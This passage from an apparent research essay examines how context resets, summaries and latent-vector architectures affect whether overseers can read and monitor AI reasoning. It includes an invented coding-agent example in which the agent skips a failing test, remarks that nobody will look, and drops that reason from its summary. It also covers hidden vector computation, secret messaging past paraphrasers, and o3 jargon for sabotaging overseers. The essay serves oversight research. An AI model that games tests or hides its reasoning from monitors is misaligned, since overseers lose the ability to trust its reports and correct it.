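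There is also a mismatch in the training data. When Llama wrote a summary, it could see all the earlier reasoning. The trained model can see only its previous summary and the current segment. Suppose the first segment established that $n$ is prime, the first summary left this out, and Llama mentioned it in the second summary. The training example then teaches the model to state a fact that isn't in front of it. Sometimes the model could work the fact out again, but it might also learn to assert things without support. (Cao and Xie found unsupported or contradictory items in summaries by an untrained model, so the problem can arise without such training as well.)

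The follow-up, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), removes this mismatch. Its summariser, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, saw only the previous summary and the current segment, and kept each summary within 1,000 tokens. The model first learned by imitation, then learned through reinforcement learning when to summarise and what to keep. The researchers report a 21% gain on AIME 2024 for R1-Distill 1.5B, 9% more than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

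The reward has two parts, multiplied together:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} \cdot \left[1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of rounds the model used, and $\varphi$ is the maximum number of rounds. With a maximum of ten, a correct answer scores 1 if the model used one round, 0.84 if it used five and 0.19 if it used all ten. Every round in an attempt, including its summary, receives the same score. The objective printed in the paper has no KL penalty.

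The second part has little effect on the reward when there are few rounds, but the training then rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, as in Delethink, which can magnify the effect. Suppose eight attempts at an easy problem are all correct, four in two rounds and four in three. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.96, with an average of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the attempts score +1 and −1 after rescaling. The scores would be the same if four attempts were correct in one round and the other four were wrong. On problems that the model can already solve reliably, the training therefore favours using one round fewer as strongly as it favours a correct answer on other problems.

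A summary might save a round by being clearer, which helps the model continue without confusion, or by leaving out a doubt that the model would otherwise go back to check. The reward is the same in both cases as long as the answer is correct.

Here is how the methods compare so far:

| | Who writes the carried text | What training rewards | Length limit on the carried text | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
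| Markovian training | The model | A higher probability of the correct answer | 50–150 tokens | Weight 0.1 |
| Delethink | The model, in the course of its reasoning | A correct final answer | About 4,100 tokens | Weight 0 |
| InftyThink | The model, imitating summaries by Llama | Nothing, since it learns from examples | Brief, by instruction | Not applicable |
| InftyThink+ | The model, after imitating summaries by Qwen3 | A correct final answer in few rounds | 1,000 tokens in the starting data | None in the printed objective |

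Summaries can lose information each time the model rewrites them. In Delethink, a sentence stays word for word until it leaves the context. In InftyThink, a fact from the first round reaches the tenth only if the model includes it in the first summary and then in each of the next eight. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the fact, it has only a 39% chance of surviving all nine. Reinforcement learning should improve the odds for facts that affect the answer, but it doesn't reward keeping the others.

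*MemAgent* (2025) extends the same approach from reasoning to long inputs. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to keep its own memory, whereas many other memory agents retrieve stored material. The model has to decide what to remember from text that someone else wrote, and it may be unable to work out later what it left out.

### A result without its reason

Coding agents accumulate long histories of files, commands and test results. When the history no longer fits in the context window, a system can replace it with a written summary, a step developers often call compaction. The following invented example shows what such a summary can omit.

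An agent has to add refunds to a payment program and make the tests pass. In its first chunk, it finds that its change sometimes refunds a customer twice, and one test catches this. After several failed repairs, it writes, "I can't fix this. I'll skip the test, and nobody is likely to look." It then summarises its progress: "Refunds added. Duplicate-refund test skipped. The other 41 tests pass. Still to do: write the report."

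In the second chunk, the agent sees the task and this summary, and reports that refunds work and that all active tests pass. Everything in the summary is true, and the second chunk contains no attempt to deceive, because the agent can no longer see why it skipped the test. A monitor that reads only the summary and the second chunk might flag the skipped test but would find no evidence of bad intent. That evidence is in the first chunk, which the operator may not have kept.

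One argument for resets was that a model has to write down its real reasons to continue from them. In this example, it needs only the decision. Leaving out the reason may even be an advantage in training. If the summary had said that the program refunds some customers twice, the agent might have worked on the problem for several more chunks and still failed. An outcome reward that depends only on whether the remaining tests pass therefore reinforces the summary that left the reason out. A reward like InftyThink+'s would favor the quicker attempt even more.

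Better tests would remove some of this incentive. If the final check included duplicate refunds, the attempt would fail, and training would favour summaries that still mentioned the problem. Outcome reward preserves the information needed to pass the checks, so it preserves the least where the checks are weak, which is also where an overseer most needs to read the reasoning.

A researcher could test summaries for this kind of loss by counting which decisions, and which reasons for them, the summaries preserve, as Cao and Xie did for mathematical items. The coverage score of Emmons and colleagues could also help if a grader read the full trace before scoring the summary. They describe their scores as a way to track how design choices affect monitorability, and as a complement to adversarial tests with models that try to evade a monitor. Both the scores and the adversarial tests would suit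 summaries that omit an inconvenient reason.

### Signs of drift in trained models

The best-known examples of strange reasoning come from OpenAI's o3. In Apollo Research and OpenAI's study of scheming, the model wrote phrases such as "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Thinkish* collects some of its recurring words, such as "watchers", which apparently means human overseers, and "fudge", which means sabotage. Schulz describes o3's reasoning as a distinct dialect that can be hard to interpret.

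Some of these words are still easy to guess from context, but other passages seem impossible to interpret. The examples show that a leading model's reasoning can depart a long way from normal English, but striking quotations are weak evidence of how common such passages are, and they don't show that the odd words help the model. Reinforcement learning might have favoured these words because they save effort, or they might be habits that persisted because they didn't lower the reward.

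Drift doesn't seem inevitable as models improve. According to *On Thinkish*, the reasoning of OpenAI's models became progressively more legible from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The essay takes this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected the drift, which is plausible but unconfirmed. DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes switches into Chinese mid-proof, even though the company has trained its models to keep to one language. The essay describes the reasoning of Anthropic's and Google's models as largely plain English.

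DeepSeek's language training may also have helped to keep Delethink's reasoning readable, because Delethink's starting model learned from R1's text. The ordinary English in the published excerpts may therefore come mostly from the starting model. It would be more informative to compare the model's text before its 1,000 steps of training in chunks, after them, and after a much longer run.

OpenAI researchers tracked monitorability during the training of the company's models o3 and GPT-5.1. They concluded that training did not materially reduce it overall at the scale they studied. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chains of thought grew shorter during training and monitorability fell. One such task was answering science questions with a hint that gave away the answer.

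These results are more compatible than they may seem. O3 could write in an odd dialect and still leave enough evidence for a monitor to detect what it was doing, while a short chain of thought in perfect English could omit the hint that determined the answer. The average is reassuring about hard tasks, where the model needs to write a lot, but less so about tasks where reasoning is optional. More tasks will fall into that second group as models improve. Models also tend to finish these tasks within a single chunk, so context resets would not help.

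Training that doesn't evaluate a model's reasoning can still change it. Marks and colleagues call this effect "feedback spillover", and Schulz draws on their experiments to describe two ways it can happen. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its output may also avoid it in its reasoning. Second, the content of the two is correlated, so penalising something in the output can reduce how often it appears in the reasoning. In one example, penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output made it mention cheating less in its reasoning, but it kept cheating.

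Splitting the reasoning into chunks wouldn't close either route, because one network still writes every chunk and the reward for the final output still affects the wording of all of them. Summaries could add another problem if the developer also shows them to users. *On Thinkish* points out that if users rate responses after reading a summary of the reasoning, their ratings favour reasoning that looks reassuring. With compaction, the summary could also serve as the agent's memory, so training that made it more reassuring could also remove facts the agent needs.

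As of October 2025, Schulz knew of no model that had developed encoded reasoning to a significant degree without researchers instructing or training it to do so. He considers pressure to write less one likely future cause, because developers pay for every token. A tight limit on summaries would put that pressure on the text that the rest of the reasoning depends on.

### Giving the message another reader

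If private conventions can develop because the writer and the reader learn together, one remedy is to give the text to a reader that doesn't learn. Schulz reviews several such proposals. In one, called incremental steering, a model in training starts the reasoning and a frozen model takes over at a random point. Training updates the first model only on the last step it wrote before the handover. A code that the frozen model can't follow would cause the attempt to fail. Nobody had implemented the idea when Schulz described it.

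Context resets seem well suited to this, because the model already has to start again from text at each one. At a randomly chosen boundary, the system could give the question and the carried text to a frozen copy of the original model. With full context, the same experiment would be harder to interpret, since the frozen model could look back at everything written so far. This method would require running a second model and might reduce accuracy somewhat, because the frozen copy would reason less well than the model in training. The copy would also share that model's original habits, so the method would mainly prevent new codes from developing.

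Another approach is to have a separate model paraphrase the text before the reasoning continues. If the reasoning model's wording drifts too far, the paraphrase will be inaccurate and the reasoning model will do worse on the task. Paraphrasing may also disrupt messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. But Schulz reports that two models explicitly trained to communicate secretly through a paraphraser eventually succeeded. He suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use, so that the model can't adapt to it. Von Recum's experiments suggest that this could lower accuracy even if the paraphrase keeps the meaning.

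Neither a frozen reader nor a paraphraser would have revealed what the coding agent in the example above left out of its summary. Both methods protect the meaning of what the model writes, but this summary was already in plain English, and any competent model could have continued from it.

A more direct approach is to train for monitorability itself, as Anwar and colleagues did when they rewarded informative reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets out a broader test. It compares three task models of 4 to 24 billion parameters before and after supervised training, reinforcement learning or distillation. During reinforcement learning, a frozen model with 122 billion parameters judges the reasoning. Three other models then act as monitors on twelve tasks in which the researchers alter the input. Because these monitors took no part in training, the test can reveal whether a model learned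 only to score well with the training judge. Training uses a single random seed, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

The same design would work for carried text. The monitors could read the full trace in one condition and only the summaries and the last chunk in the other. If they detected the altered input much less often in the second condition, the summaries would be leaving out information that was in the reasoning.

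## Carrying vectors forward instead of text

A model that carries forward a fixed number of vectors instead of text can reason at any length with a constant amount of memory, but an overseer can then read only what the model happens to write along the way. These designs differ in how much unwritten information they carry and in whether the model can keep building on it over many steps without writing any of it down. That ability affects how elaborate a hidden line of reasoning could become.

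### One token and its cached activations

Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits, compared with about 17 for many open models. Sheffield and colleagues set out the rest of its configuration. The model has 26 layers, its keys and values are 256 numbers long, and each number takes 16 bits. Even if every layer stores only one key and one value for a token, the cache for that token holds

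$$2 \times 26 \times 256 \times 16 = 212{,}992 \text{ bits}$$

or nearly 12,000 times as much as the token itself. This applies to recent tokens. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, so for an older token the system needs to keep the keys and values of just four layers. That is still 32,768 bits, about 1,800 times the token.

These figures describe storage space, and a model may use little of it. As long as the text is kept with the activations, the model can recompute the activations from it, so they add no information. The difference in size matters when a system deletes the text and keeps the vectors, because the vectors have ample room for conclusions from the deleted passage. Someone who had saved the full trace could rerun the model and get the same vectors, but still couldn't read them.

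### A running state of fixed size

Some architectures limit memory without ever deleting anything. Instead of caching a key and a value for every token, a linear-attention layer keeps a single matrix $S$ and adds each token's contribution to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The query $q$, key $k$ and value $v$ play the same roles as in ordinary attention, written here as column vectors. Multiplying the matrix by a query returns a mixture of all the stored values, with more weight on those whose keys resemble the query. With vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix has 16,384 entries, however many tokens have been processed. An ordinary cache grows by 256 numbers per token for each attention head, so it becomes larger than the matrix after 64 tokens.

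The drawback is that old and new entries pile up in the same place and interfere with one another. DeltaNet, a refinement of linear attention, reduces this by looking up what the matrix already holds under the new key and overwriting part of it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much of the old value to replace. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole matrix a little at each step, so older information fades. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, likewise updates a fixed-size state after every token.

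Nobody can read such a state directly, because each entry sums contributions from many tokens, with no record of which token contributed what. Deleting text from the context also leaves its contribution in the state. To get the effect of a Delethink reset, the operator would have to clear the state and have the model reread the question and the carried text. Deleting only the text would take less compute, but the deleted reasoning could still influence the model.

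Test-time training goes further and stores the context in the model's weights by running small training updates while the model is answering. Memory use again stays constant, and the updates record the context as slight changes to a very large number of weights.

### Compressed caches and lasting memories

A model can also learn to compress its cache. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Mu and colleagues used "gist tokens" to condense a long context into a small set of activations that a system can store and reuse. During training, an attention mask hides the original text from everything after the gist tokens, so later tokens can get information from that text only through the activations at the gist token positions. The gist tokens are always the same, so reading them reveals nothing about the text they condense.

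If an operator keeps the original text, an overseer can read it instead of the vectors. But the overseer can't compare the two to see what the compression left out, which is fairly easy with a written summary. When the coding agent skipped a test and dropped the reason from its summary, a reader with both documents could spot the omission. With a compressed cache, a researcher would have to test what the vectors contain, for instance by asking the model questions it can answer only from them.

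An agent could save activation vectors at the end of one session and load them in the next, or send them to another agent in place of a written message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model can read such a memory, process it further and write it back, the amount of unwritten computation behind it can grow without limit. If an agent did this once a day, its memory after a hundred days could reflect a hundred days of hidden work, and the log of the last session might contain no sign of it.

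Sheffield and colleagues consider these slow loops opaque, but somewhat less worrying than loops that run at every token. They are more concerned about large groups of agents exchanging vectors. Developing models that reason in vectors may take a lot of research, but once a company has them, connecting them to one another could be easy.

Latent state contains no readable text for anyone, including the company that built the model, though people sometimes confuse it with encrypted text. A provider can shorten a customer's conversation, encrypt the result and have the customer's software send it back with the next request. Without the key, customers and outside researchers can't read the encrypted block or tell whether it contains text or activations. If it contains a written summary, the provider can decrypt it, and its staff and monitoring systems can read it like any other text. If it contains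 activations, decrypting it produces only numbers.

### Measuring the longest unwritten computation

Opaque serial depth is one way to compare these designs. To define it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the computation a system does to reach its answer as one circuit of simple operations, called gates, each taking at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. Gates on separate paths can run at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

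Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ without being enormously larger than the network, and $P$ is a path through $C$. The size limit rules out a giant table listing the output for every possible input, which would make almost any computation look shallow. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable, such as the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next.

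Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so researchers calculate upper limits on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits by hand of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Their automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher but takes seconds instead of hours.

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave room for judgement about this. They suggest, for example, testing whether someone can answer questions about the reasoning from the information at that point, or considering what training optimised that information for. Sheffield and colleagues, who first published their work on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2026, developed the second idea into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. They call their version NLS depth,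 for depth separated by "natural-language-rooted" nodes.

Under this rule, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to use tokens of that kind by imitating human-made material such as prose or computer code. The developer must not add new kinds of output or train the model to use the tokens to encode something else. Without the ban on encoding, a company could follow the rule while training one network to turn activations into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into activations. The system would seem to reason in words, but the words would only encode the vectors.

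For a standard transformer, the paper gives an approximation:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $S$ is the number of tokens in the context, and $d$ is now the width of the model, meaning the length of the vector that each layer passes to the next. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. For a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, which gives

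$$64 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 64 \times 86 = 5{,}504$$

Doubling the number of layers would double this figure, but doubling the context would add only 64.

The two papers' depth figures aren't comparable because they allow different gates. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which lowers Gemma 3 1B's depth to 1,954. Because depth depends on the gates allowed, they suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

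### Resets in text and handovers in vectors

In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, every written token counts as readable, so the depth is that of a single forward pass (one trip through the layers), however long the reasoning gets. Sheffield and colleagues treat text summaries, text memories and text messages between agents the same way. Delethink, InftyThink and a coding agent that compacts its history into words would therefore all have a depth of about 5,500 on the example model.

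Ordinary reasoning that keeps its whole cache would too. By this measure, a context reset brings no real benefit, because a full cache gives the model more hidden material to work with but not a longer chain of hidden steps. The shorter context lowers the figure only slightly, to 5,248 at 8,192 tokens. Clearing the cache may still help by making the model lose unwritten information, but depth doesn't measure how much it loses.

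Vectors lengthen the chain of hidden computation when they re-enter at a lower layer than the one that produced them. Suppose Delethink, in its 23-chunk setup, passed each new chunk a vector from the top layer and fed it in at the bottom. A hidden computation could then continue across chunks, through one forward pass in each, for a depth of up to 23 × 5,504, or about 127,000. If the system instead kept the ordinary cached activations and put each one back at its own layer, the depth would stay at 5,504.

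| What the example model carries forward | Forward passes in the longest hidden chain | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| All its text and cached activations | 1 | 5,500 |
| Copied text or a written summary | 1 | 5,500 |
| A top-layer vector at each boundary, 23 chunks | 23 | 127,000 |
| A top-layer vector at every token, 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 5.5 million |

By comparison, building bigger transformers increases depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that current trends would raise depth by about 22% a year. At that rate, a 23-fold increase would take roughly 16 years.

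Linear-attention and state-space models are harder to classify. They pass a state from each token to the next, as other recurrent networks do. The limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive for recurrent networks in general grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the hidden chain in linear attention can be much shorter than the text because its updates can be combined. Each update multiplies the old state by something and adds something, so two in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 131,072 updates in 17 rounds.

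Sheffield and colleagues assign Mamba only moderately more depth than a similar transformer. They assign DeltaNets somewhat more, because merging their updates takes more work. Kimi-K3, a recent open model that uses a version of Gated DeltaNet, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. The researchers find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the same depth had come from adding layers.

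This reasoning concerns how quickly an ideal circuit could compute the state. It doesn't make the state more readable. A model that keeps its state through a context reset still carries forward traces of text that no one can see in its context.

### Feeding the top layer back to the bottom

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, deliberately build the path that ordinary transformers lack. A standard model computes a long vector at its top layer, uses it to choose one token and discards it. Their model also feeds the vector back in at the bottom, together with the chosen token:

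$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer vector from the previous step and $e_t$ is the vector for the token. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, so the hidden vector supplies the content while the token controls how much of each part gets through. In the test model, a token carries under 17 bits. The vector has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, nearly 1,500 times as much.

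The model still writes ordinary text, and computation per token rises by less than 1%. Training takes more compute. Because of the recurrence, the model would normally have to process each training text one token at a time, which is very slow. Instead, it trains normally for the first three-quarters of the run, then processes each text in two or three passes. Each pass handles all the tokens in parallel, using the vectors from the pass before.

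Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. After instruction tuning, a billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 70.7% on the school mathematics test GSM8K with the feedback switched on. A standard model scored 68.4% with the same amount of text and 70.1% with a trillion tokens. But the extra passes raised this model's training compute by half, so the method reduced the text needed for training but not the compute. Nobody has shown that the gains hold for large models.

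In some settings the feedback also made the reasoning shorter, perhaps because the model may no longer need to write down every intermediate result. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the model had learned from examples written by models that do write everything out. If so, reinforcement learning with the feedback on might make the reasoning shorter again.

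The paper warns that the design makes chains of thought harder to monitor. It also claims that feedback adds no depth to the model's computation as text gets longer, which is consistent with the figures above despite seeming to contradict them. A standard transformer already runs one forward pass after another, and feedback doesn't change the total depth. But the entire sequence of passes can now run on vectors, so the opaque part of that depth grows from one forward pass to all of them.

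One of their own experiments suggests that the trained models use very little of this. To resume a saved conversation, a system has to rebuild the hidden vectors from the text. Rebuilding them exactly would take one step per token, but three parallel passes over the text came very close. With vectors rebuilt this way, the model chose the same next token 99.88% of the time on four mathematical solutions averaging 420 tokens. Three passes can only reproduce hidden chains up to three forward passes long, so longer chains apparently made almost no difference to the output. This may be because training used at most three passes. The test covered only one small model and four solutions, and training directly on long runs of feedback could produce a different result.

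*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer draw on the deeper layers at the previous token. This adds about 1.1% to the compute for each token. On a model with 1.6 billion parameters, it helped as much as training on 1.38 times as much text. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy across seventeen tests from 45.1% to 47.0%. The paper lists nine other designs that feed vectors from one token to a later one, including one by ByteDance, and eight of them date from 2025 or 2026. The gains so far are modest, but this kind of design adds little compute when the model is in use, which makes it tempting for companies.

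Context resets would be more useful for oversight in such models than in ordinary ones. If a system discarded the feedback vectors at each boundary and carried over only text, a hidden chain could not continue past the end of its chunk. A chunk of 8,000 tokens would still allow a chain of thousands of forward passes, but not one that lasted through a very long task.

### Tokens that nobody can read

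Ramji and colleagues at IBM Research took nearly the opposite approach. In their Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model passes only discrete tokens from one step to the next, but it draws them from a set of 64 new tokens that have no meaning in any human language. It produces up to 128 of these tokens in place of written reasoning, then answers in ordinary text.

The new tokens have no meaning for the model at first either. To make them useful, the researchers gave the model a question, a written solution and a string of abstract tokens, then trained it to answer with the written solution masked. Anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the activations at the abstract tokens. They then trained the model to produce the abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, they used reinforcement learning to reward strings of abstract tokens that led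 to good answers.

The table compares the result with ordinary written reasoning, using Qwen3-8B and similar training for both. Token counts include the answer.

| Test | Written reasoning: score | Tokens | Abstract tokens: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
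| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and scored less than two points lower. The AIME results are less impressive. The model could produce at most 128 abstract tokens, so over 3,300 of the tokens it used on AIME must have been ordinary text in the answer, and it probably still worked through the hardest problems in words. The researchers also left these models' built-in thinking mode off, so they didn't compare their method with the models' best reasoning.

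Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the model's answers evidently depend on their order. Ramji and colleagues also found that the model uses a few of the tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. They suggest that the tokens could offer a new way to monitor reasoning, but the frequency pattern doesn't reveal what any token means, and the paper doesn't translate them.

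A choice among 64 tokens carries six bits, so the longest possible string, at 128 tokens, carries 768 bits. That is less than half the capacity of the 100-token texts that Viteri and colleagues used for school mathematics. Limiting how much a model can pass forward therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read it. Sheffield and colleagues considered a simpler definition of depth, under which any sufficiently narrow channel would count as readable. They noted that it would give Abstract Chain-of-Thought the same low depth as reasoning in English. Under their main definition, the new tokens don't count as readable, and 128 of them multiply the depth by up to 128.

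### Vectors that turn back into words

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, writes a whole block of text at once. It starts with random tokens and revises the entire block repeatedly until the text settles. Between revisions, it passes on its current guess at the text along with a vector for every position. Researchers found that they could replace these vectors with readable tokens.

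Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the model's depth both ways. If the vectors count as unreadable, a hidden computation can run through all 48 revisions, and the depth is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is 21,235. If the vectors count as readable, DiffusionGemma's depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. The higher figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

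To decide between the two, the researchers tested how much of the vectors the model needs. Each vector is a mixture of the vectors for ordinary tokens, with more likely tokens given more weight. The researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, and flattened out the rest. Scores on mathematics, science and programming tests didn't fall. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or words with a similar meaning. The researchers also tested how well monitors could detect facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and the results were about equally good for the two models.

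This is good evidence that little is hidden in DiffusionGemma's vectors, but the result depends on design choices that other developers may not make. The mixing step pushes the vectors towards the meanings of real words, whereas feeding a top-layer vector straight back into the model does not. Engels and colleagues add that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors harder to interpret. Readable steps also don't fully explain the process, because at each revision any word in the block can influence any other, including the words before it.

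Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth. They value the interpretability work but doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect the methods to become less effective as models grow. The disagreement is partly about what the depth number is for. A company can use a rule based on design to spot a problem before it spends money on training, while a test like the one by Engels and colleagues needs a finished model and would have to be repeated after every major change.

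DiffusionGemma passes only text between blocks. When it finishes a block, the system adds the tokens to the prompt and starts the next block with fresh vectors, so even on the pessimistic count, no hidden chain runs through the feedback vectors from one block to the next.

### When a shared cache opens a longer path

A measure for saving memory can also accidentally create a hidden chain. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Ten loops give ten times the depth of the block. The usual reassurance is that the depth stops there because the model then has to write a token.

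That holds if each loop has its own section of the cache. Then the third loop on a new token can use what the third loop produced for earlier tokens, and information moves only from earlier loops to later ones. But ten sections take ten times the memory of one, and Geiping and colleagues list sharing the cache between loops as a way their design saves memory.

Suppose the system keeps only five sections, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. On the next token, the first loop reads the sixth loop's results from the token before. Those results pass through five more loops and are stored in the same section, where they are available for the following token. Each token adds five loops to the chain. After 1,000 tokens, a hidden computation could be about 5,000 loops long, even though the model never ran more than ten loops on any one token. The written tokens could all be meaningless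 filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this kind of sharing would increase depth very substantially, in proportion to the number of tokens.

The argument doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, or to looped ones that keep their loops separate. It also shows only that a path exists. Training without sharing doesn't reward a model for learning to use the path, and the overwriting might garble the results too much to support a long calculation. Reinforcement learning with sharing would be riskier, because it could reward a model for learning to use the path. A developer could test whether a model uses it by having the model write filler while solving problems with many dependent steps, with and without sharing.

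Limiting loops per token is therefore not enough to limit hidden reasoning. A company's statement about its model's depth also means little unless the company specifies whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole answer. That ambiguity is part of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the depth figure misleads

Depth can make a harmless design look bad. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, repeats a simple normalising step many times in each layer, which adds 200 to the depth per layer, or 12,200 over 61 layers. Yet each of these calculations takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so the repeated step couldn't support hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition and suggest that each path might be weighted by how much computation it contains.

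The figure can also miss an increase in hidden computation. If a thousand agents pass vectors to each other at the same time, they can do far more unreadable work than one agent could, without making the longest chain much longer. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure for this, the largest amount of computation in any group of models connected by unreadable state. This measure would also miss a model that learns to do several steps of reasoning in one forward pass and leaves them out of its text, because neither the architecture nor the amount of computation changes.

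The most serious gap is that depth doesn't depend on whether the text stays legible. A token counts as readable because of how the model first learned to use it, even if later training changes its meaning. Strange passages like those from o3 therefore leave the depth unchanged. Reinforcement learning could turn the example model's chain of thought into complete gibberish, and its depth would still be 5,504. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because a company can't know before training how legible the reasoning will be. They also worried that requiring legible text would encourage companies to train models to write reasoning that looks clean, which could make it less honest.

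## What developers could be asked to keep, and what it would cost

Reasoning can have low depth or be readable and still not be useful to overseers, so anyone who wants developers to keep it useful has to ask for several things. The table lists six features of bounded-context designs. The words "inference" and "estimate" mark judgements that go beyond published findings.

| Feature | What an overseer gains | Would efficiency alone preserve it? | Cost |
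|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only carryover | Can read everything that passes between chunks | Not reliably, because vectors hold more (inference) | Gives up possible savings, such as 11.6 times fewer tokens on one mathematics test |
| No second route for information | Knows the answer can't use removed material that the text omits | Clearing the cache: partly (inference). Removing the question: no | Rereading the carried text. Removing the question also cost 3.6 points of accuracy on average |
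| Size limit | Has less to read before the final answer | Yes, because the savings come from it | Lower accuracy when later steps need deleted facts |
| Pressure toward ordinary language | Meets fewer private codes | No | Unknown effect on accuracy, plus running a reference model during training (inference) |
| Stored full trace | Can look up reasons that a summary left out | Partly, because agents also use their history | About 4 megabytes per million tokens (estimate), plus security and privacy risks |
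| Regular tests of causal reliance | Learns whether answers depend on the text | No (inference) | Small compared with training (estimate) |

Developers usually carry text forward today largely because existing models already read and write it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that developers adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, and that its value for safety was a coincidence. They could abandon it for the same reason if vectors worked better. So far, unreadable reasoning seems to have a smaller advantage on hard problems. The 11.6-fold saving in the table fell to less than threefold on AIME.

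A company would also have an incentive to clear the cache only partly. Keeping the old activations of the carried text would save the compute needed to reread it, but any unwritten information in those activations would survive the reset.

### Keeping the trace and checking it

A million tokens of reasoning take up about 4 megabytes when stored as text, at about four bytes per token. The cache for Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 125,000 bytes per token, some 30,000 times as much. A company can therefore clear the cache, store the text, and still save nearly all of the space.

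The larger drawback is the security risk. A stored trace may contain customers' private information, and a rival that obtained it could use it to train a model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions that one advantage of reasoning outsiders can't read is that it protects against this kind of copying, called distillation. Restricting access and deleting traces on fixed dates would reduce both risks, though deleting them early would also limit later investigations.

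Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens in the model's context and discards many of the tokens in between. This is close to what Delethink does. He groups it with designs that can destroy some or all of a model's chain of thought, but the operator can store a copy of the discarded text elsewhere and still save the same amount of memory on the chip.

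Developers even have a commercial reason to keep some of the history. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that each time its coding tool Codex compresses a long session into a summary, it can lose details such as why a fix failed. With Astra, Codex can instead carry written notes from one context window to the next, and earlier windows stay searchable. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks.

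However, OpenAI describes searching earlier messages and tool outputs for details such as a request or a test result. A programmer needs those, but an overseer also needs the reasoning. If the agent that skipped the duplicate-refund test had worked this way, its history would show that it skipped the test but might not include its remark that nobody was likely to look. A request to store the trace should therefore explicitly include the chain of thought.

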